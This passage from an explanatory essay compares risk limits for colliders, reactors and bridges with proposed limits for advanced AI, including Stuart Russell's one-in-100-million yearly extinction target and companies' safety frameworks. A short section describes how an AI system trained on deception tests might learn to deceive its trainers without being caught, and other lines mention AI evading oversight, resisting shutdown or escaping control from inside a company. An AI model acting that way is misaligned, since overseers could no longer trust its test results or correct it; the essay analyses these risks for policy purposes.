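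Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, a hundred times the highest number Kent thought most people would accept for the earlier collider at Brookhaven. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster could then be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it would be bold to assume either figure without further argument. They stressed that their numbers were only illustrations, but concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

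They did praise one part of the case for the LHC. A 2008 paper by the physicists Giddings and Mangano gives three arguments, each of which covers a way that the previous one could fail:

- Several different physical theories predict that microscopic black holes would decay quickly.
- If the black holes didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago.
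- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But arguments can have common-cause failures, just as machines can. The same two physicists wrote all three, and the arguments rely on some of the same physics. If 1 percent of the possible flaws would undermine all three, the chance that they are all wrong is 1 in 100,000, as with the redundant channels.

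Ord and colleagues therefore suggest having other people repeat the calculations and try to reach the same estimate from different theories. They also recommend a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real, working against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. They think such methods could in many cases make errors hundreds or thousands of times less likely.

### Evidence from things that have survived

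The Earth's survival through billions of years of cosmic ray collisions is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because of the observer selection effect that also complicates estimates of natural extinction risk. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, note that even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, any living observers would still find that their own region had always survived.

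One solution is to look at objects whose destruction wouldn't have killed us. The other planets in the solar system have lasted 4.6 billion years without turning into black holes or strange matter, and many stars are over 10 billion years old. This evidence fails only if such a disaster would also have reached the Earth.

Vacuum decay would do that. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a collision might start a bubble of more stable space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. We could never see one coming, so we can't use the survival of other planets and stars to estimate how often this happens.

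Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They take an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiply it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until then if catastrophes come every τ years on average. Only 5 percent of observers would be on planets that formed as late as ours if τ were 2.5 billion years, and only 0.1 percent if it were 1.1 billion years. They conclude that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

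The scientists who assessed the Brookhaven collider had estimated that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing by 1,000 gives a bound on the risk from accelerators:

10⁻⁹ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻¹² a year.

This is a thousandth of the limit in the asteroid test, but 1,000 times Kent's strictest figure for people alive today. Tegmark and Bostrom say that uncertainty about planet formation and cosmic rays could change their result somewhat but not dramatically.

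The larger doubt is whether the whole approach is sound. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that it isn't, the bound of 10⁻¹² holds only if the yearly risk under an unsound approach is below one in a billion. Ord and colleagues note that the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the selection effect in its safety case. The correction strengthened the case, but it also shows that experts can overlook a significant flaw.

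Like the bound from human history, Tegmark and Bostrom's bound doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases.

### What can a designer do without a number?

If designers can't show that a failure is rare enough, they can try to make it less harmful. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. To reach a stricter target, they had to add separate safety systems.

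Containment can make a failure reversible in the same way. Suppose a dangerous process goes out of control once in 10,000 runs, and its containment fails once in 1,000 such accidents. If the two failures are independent, something escapes once in 10 million runs. By the rule of three, engineers would need 30,000 runs to check the first figure and 3,000 deliberate trials to check the second. Checking the combined figure directly would take 30 million runs. Engineers could also learn from the contained accidents. The main danger is a common cause, such as an earthquake that both starts the accident and cracks the containment.

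Designers can also limit how long a machine runs. If tests show only that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 an hour, running it for ten hours a year keeps the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000. If it ran all year, the risk could be as high as 8.4 percent. Limiting use is practical for an experiment but much less so for a technology that people depend on every day.

A third possibility is to introduce a new system on a small scale and expand its use as evidence of safety accumulates, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. An early failure then affects few people, and engineers can correct the fault before the system becomes common.

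If the first failure is final, extending a system's use in small stages doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. Suppose a system has run safely for 1,000 hours and nobody has any other evidence about its failure rate. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it has about a 1 percent chance of failing in the next ten hours. After each success, a slightly longer stage carries the same 1 percent risk. But the chance of getting from 1,000 hours to a billion without a failure is 1,000 divided by a billion, or one in a million, however many stages there are.

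Releasing a technology in stages helps with an irreversible danger only if people learn more between stages than that nothing has gone wrong yet, or if the early versions are too weak to do permanent harm. If the early versions are weak, designers have to judge how far a safe record applies to the next, stronger version.

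## What targets have been proposed for advanced AI, and what do developers use?

AI companies release their systems in stages, each usually stronger than the last, so they have to keep judging how far the safety record of earlier systems applies to the new one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks companies should have to keep the risk of extinction below about 1 in 100 million a year. The companies mostly set limits on what a system can do, without giving a probability of disaster.

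### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell stated this limit on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI, he said the risk should be comparable to the background risk from asteroids, or lower. He said the range people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his answer.

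A civilisation exactly at this limit would last 100 million years on average, with a median of about 69 million. Its risk per century would be one in a million. Over a million years the risk would come to 1 percent, about a tenth of the risk allowed by a 90 percent chance of surviving that long. But with 8 billion people alive, the limit allows 80 expected deaths a year. Kent guessed that most people would set the limit for the Brookhaven collider somewhere below ten deaths in total.

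The comparison with asteroids is roughly accurate, since Russell's limit is at the top of the estimated range for the asteroid risk. But the limit is ten times looser than the usual version of the asteroid test, and it is open to the same objections.

Russell also argues from nuclear power in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). If the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, he says, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

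This argument gives the number much weaker support. The starting figure varies between sources. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports Russell's example as a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown. Regulators' customary limit for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is a thousand times looser than the figure Russell gave Whitworth. Dividing that limit by 10 to 100, as Russell does, would allow an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year.

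The division is also hard to justify, because extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell puts the death toll from Chernobyl at around 4,000. The world's population is 2 million times larger. If we start from 1 in 10 million a year and tighten the limit in proportion to the number of deaths, we get 1 in 20 trillion. Reactor standards can therefore support almost any limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20 trillion, and Russell's choice within that range depends on the asteroids.

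At a summit in India in February 2026, Stuart Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, not just extinction, as NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reported. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid would have its own limit, much as the FAA has separate limits for major and catastrophic failures.

### How far above the limit are the published estimates?

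Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The constant yearly risk that produces 10 percent over ten years is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05 percent,

which is about a million times Russell's limit. It implies a mean lifespan of about 95 years.

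Most people who give such estimates don't say what period they cover. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated 10 to 20 percent. But in 2024 he said he personally thought it was more than 50 percent, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book arguing against superintelligence. The table shows how many times higher than Russell's limit each estimate is if the risk is spread evenly over ten years or a hundred.

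| Total risk | Who has given a figure like this | Multiple of the limit, over 10 years | Multiple of the limit, over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AI researchers in a 2023 survey (median, one wording) | 510,000 | 51,000 |
| 10% | The same survey (another wording); Sundar Pichai of Google | 1 million | 105,000 |
| 20% | Musk; the top of Hinton's public range | 2.2 million | 220,000 |
| 25% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2.8 million | 290,000 |
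| 50% | Hinton's personal view (he said "more than") | 6.7 million | 690,000 |

Russell's multiples differ between interviews. The 100,000 to a million he gave Whitworth fits a total risk of 10 percent spread over a century or a decade. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he said in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He would get that multiple by dividing total risks of 10 to 50 percent by a yearly limit of 1 in 100 million, which is correct only if the whole risk falls within one year.

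None of these estimates is a measurement. Russell testified that he didn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 percent came from, other than that it was Acemoglu's best guess. The estimates also don't all refer to the same event. Amodei's 25 percent is for catastrophic harm to humanity, which people could survive.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and the vulnerability of what is exposed to it. He objects that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard, and asks what could be about as bad as extinction. A reactor limit specifies core damage, which engineers can define and detect. A limit for AI would have to specify a failure just as clearly. Separate figures for misuse by terrorists and for a system that escapes human control would be more useful than one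 figure for both.

The risk also probably isn't constant. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems couldn't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down, though Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same New Delhi panel as Russell, doesn't expect a catastrophe in the next five years. Her view is compatible with Hubinger's if nearly all of his 10 percent falls in the second half of the decade, which would make the yearly risk in those five years about 2 percent.

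OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist" in its filing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TechRadar's *‘This is a real risk, we all could die’* reported that the judge stopped the discussion when the subject came up at the trial.

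The estimates are speculative, but even the lowest figure in the table is about 50,000 times Russell's limit. Anyone arguing that AI already meets the limit would need a reason to think that every estimate is too high by at least that factor.

### What would an engineer from another industry accept?

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares AI with an oil refinery. MIRI is a research group that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, and the paper's author assessed risks at ExxonMobil before turning to AI. The author says the highest yearly risk that managers of a well-run American refinery routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. An average American has about the same chance of dying in a car crash each year.

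People sometimes accept much higher risks. NASA's threshold for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and the actual rate for crewed launches has been closer to 1 in 100. Astronauts know the risk and volunteer for it. American highway bridges carry people who haven't thought about the risk, and their designers aim for a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or 1 in 320,000 a year.

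For AI, the engineer compares the survey's median of 5 to 10 percent with Compton's supposed limit of three in a million for the first atomic test. Even 5 percent is nearly 17,000 times higher. In a mature industry, the engineer writes, a risk of that size would stop operations immediately. The comparison assumes that Compton's disputed figure is correct. The engineer also concedes that it compares the total risk from a whole field with standards for one project in one year, and that it leaves out the benefits of AI and the lives of future people.

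Refinery managers also want to know the residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures. The engineer very roughly expects an international ban on superintelligence to cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in safety research to cut it by another factor of 10. Together, they would reduce a 5 percent risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, which is still at least 17 times Compton's figure. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its own residual risk.

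Manheim's argument about dependence gives another reason for a strict limit, which applies even if no AI system ever tries to harm anyone. Hospitals, banks and power grids may all come to rely on AI. A service that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million still fails 1,000 times a day. This is a minor problem for a search engine, because users can ignore a bad result and try again. It would be much more serious if the failures all came at once, or if people had forgotten how to manage without the service. The reliability that society needs therefore depends on whether it keeps a way to recover, and a single reliability target for all AI would be too strict for most uses and too loose for a few.

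### Developers' capability thresholds

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds. When a system reaches a stated level of ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI was progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. At that rate, an advance like the one between two of its earlier models, o1 and o3, would take a fifth of the time.

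Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test for a capability before release, but can't test for a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that a capability is only a proxy for risk, because risk also depends on who has access to the system and what is happening in the world.

Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and an AI system raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The yearly risk that at least one succeeds rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If the equipment then becomes cheaper and 1,000 groups try, the risk rises to nearly 10 percent. A company that watched only its capability threshold would see no reason to act, because the system's capabilities haven't changed.

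*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close many of the gaps without new science.

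No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. Several described the severity alone:

| Company | What the framework specified | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | The acceptable probability of that harm |
| xAI | A threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Any tolerance for loss of control |
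| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Definitions of those terms, and any acceptance criteria for AI that pursues the wrong goals |

In the first section's terms, these companies specified a failure but not a number or a unit. OpenAI's definition would fit a yearly limit of 1 in 10 as well as one of 1 in 10 million.

The companies also said almost nothing about how they decided what level of risk to accept. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can trick a system into helping with a forbidden request. Measures to show that people would keep control of a system were even weaker, with a median score of 6 percent.

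Stelling and colleagues judged only what the companies had written down, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own policy could score well. The scores also apply only to the frameworks as they stood then, and companies often revise them. A written limit is still useful because if a company states how much risk it accepts, outsiders can see when it later accepts more.

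Governments have begun to give these frameworks legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. If the framework contains no probability limit, the state can't fine a company for exceeding one, whereas in aviation the regulator sets the limit.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to set criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin has to allow for tests that understate a system's abilities, improvements after the tests, and users who get around the safeguards. A company that expects its tests to miss some ability should therefore act well before the measured ability reaches the threshold. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, hold back the system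 or withdraw it. The paper found that companies often leave out the margin.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers want each developer to use one to argue that the chance of a catastrophe during a given period of deployment is below an agreed threshold. Under Russell's limit, the threshold for a three-month deployment would be 1 in 400 million. So far, companies have used safety cases only for some of their risks. Safety cases work best for mature technologies whose dangers engineers understand, and a well-written one could create false confidence if it misses a danger that nobody has thought of.

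Any risk limit would need to apply before a company releases a system to the public. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and a system that could escape human control might do so from inside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public release.

### Can a limit work if nobody can measure the risk?

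*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the methods used for reactors are hard to apply to AI. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a serious accident from the chances of smaller events, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump. This works if engineers can list the ways a machine might fail. A general-purpose AI system can do an enormous number of things in situations its developers never considered, and they can't fully explain why it does them. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that there was still no agreement on how best to model these risks.

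Russell agrees that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. But he thinks a company must show that its system's risk is below the limit before deploying it, so it can't use ignorance as a defence. Similarly, an airline can't justify carrying passengers on a new aircraft by saying that nobody knows how likely it is to crash.

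No known method would let a company show that it meets Russell's limit. Testing alone would require 300 million years without a failure. Even if a theoretical argument had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the yearly chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100,000. The limit would therefore ban any system powerful enough to cause extinction until researchers find a much better kind of evidence. Russell thinks they can find it. He is working on systems that would let people switch them off, and he favours computer chips that would check whether software was safe before running it. He calls this "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" and says the industry isn't on it.

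For weaker systems, a developer could try to show that the system is incapable of causing extinction. Staying below a capability threshold would then be part of the evidence that the system meets a probability limit. But the tests would have to be very reliable. Suppose 1 in 100 new systems has a dangerous capability, the tests miss 1 in 100 of those, and a missed system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing extinction. The risk from each release is then 1 in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's yearly limit.

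An AI system may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Some tests check whether a system will deceive its trainers when given the opportunity. If developers then train the system to do well on those tests, they may teach it to deceive them without getting caught. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on the road, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. Such training would turn an evident failure into a hidden one, so the measured risk would fall while the true risk might rise.

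These difficulties make Russell's limit nearly useless for certifying that a powerful system is safe. They weaken his claim that today's developers are nowhere near the limit much less, because a 1 percent risk is a million times as high as 1 in 100 million, and the claim would hold even if the estimates were very wrong.

### Is it a yearly risk at all?

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) separates estimates of the risk from AI over ten or fifty years from estimates of the one-off risk from an event such as the invention of a new kind of AI. A yearly limit on risk doesn't fit well if the main danger comes when people first build something more intelligent than themselves.

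However, a regulator can use a risk budget, which counts a one-off risk against the yearly allowance. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would use up 100,000 years' worth of that allowance. Someone who wants humanity to last millions of years might consider this acceptable if almost no risk followed.

Russell expects the risk to continue after a successful launch. He told Whitworth that advanced AI would be like the whole world boarding a plane that takes off and never lands, so it "has to work perfectly for ever". If he is right, advanced AI would need two risk limits, one for the transition and another for each year after it. A company could meet the first limit and still leave an unacceptably high yearly risk.

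### Benefits and competitors

AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Ord puts the risk from those at 1 in 30 over the next century, or about 1 in 2,900 a year. If AI halved that yearly risk, it would remove 17,000 times as much risk as Russell's limit allows, so a regulator would have to consider both the risk AI adds and the risk it removes.

This is a serious objection to a limit as low as Russell's, but it doesn't justify the risks in the table. At 1 percent a year, AI would still add about 60 times as much risk as it removed. If the danger from AI ended after ten years, the reduction in pandemic risk would have to continue for about 620 years to make up for it. AI might also make pandemics more likely. Axios mentions a RAND report on nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. (The trade-offs that Jones and Bostrom calculate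 also include wealth and longer lives, which a limit on extinction leaves out.)

Another objection is that a company that held back would only let its rivals overtake it. Whether stopping would reduce the risk depends on where the danger comes from. If five companies each add an independent risk of 1 percent a year and one of them stops, the total yearly risk falls from 4.9 percent to 3.9 percent. But if the danger lies in the first superintelligent system, and a rival would build one a few months later anyway, stopping hardly changes the total risk, and could raise it if the company that stopped was the most careful.

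Company leaders say they are in the second situation. According to Gilman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have said that they would stop if everyone else did. Another chief executive told Russell privately that governments would step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best outcome he could hope for. Regulators of aircraft and reactors have always learned from accidents of that kind, but nobody can ensure that people would survive the first serious AI accident.

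The argument about rivals supports a limit that binds every company, which is what Russell wants. In September 2026 he compared a voluntary slowdown to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quotes him as asking for "a barrier across the track", which companies could pass only by showing that their systems were safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. A barrier in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to continue.

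Governments can already stop an AI release. Gilman reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 system three days after release because tests had shown alarming abilities in cyberattack. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The order was based on a capability, as the companies' own frameworks are, and officials did not need to calculate a probability to issue it.

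### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Developers often consider marginal risk, which is the risk their system adds to what already exists. This is reasonable, because a chatbot that refuses to explain something anyone can find in a library makes nobody safer. European transport regulators use a similar test when they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

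*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that AI companies compare new systems with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous system, or a competitor's. The last two baselines shift whenever the company or its competitor releases a more dangerous system. The review warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps rising although each increase looks small.

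Suppose a company may release any system that is no more than 20 percent riskier than its last one. If it releases two systems a year and uses the whole allowance each time, the risk after ten years is 38 times what it was at the start, even though the company has never broken its rule. If the first system's risk was 1 in 100 million a year, the twentieth release after it would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 2.6 million.

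Standards can weaken faster when developers compare their systems with those of competitors. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, both OpenAI and Anthropic let themselves consider rivals' actions when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer had already released a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta promised to stop development only if its system would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise could lapse if a rival's system had the same capability.

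Anthropic's reasoning may be correct for one company at one moment. If terrorists can already get everything they need from a competitor, a second source may help them little. But the reasoning fails when the dangers are separate. If two systems each have a 1 percent yearly risk of escaping human control, for different reasons, the total risk is about 2 percent a year, even though the second system is no worse than the first. And if several companies have the same clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for everyone.

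A fixed baseline would prevent most of this drift. Companies could compare each new system with the world before general-purpose AI, or in a particular year, and keep that baseline however much their competitors changed. They would still need to share a limit on their combined risk, as with an extinction-risk budget.
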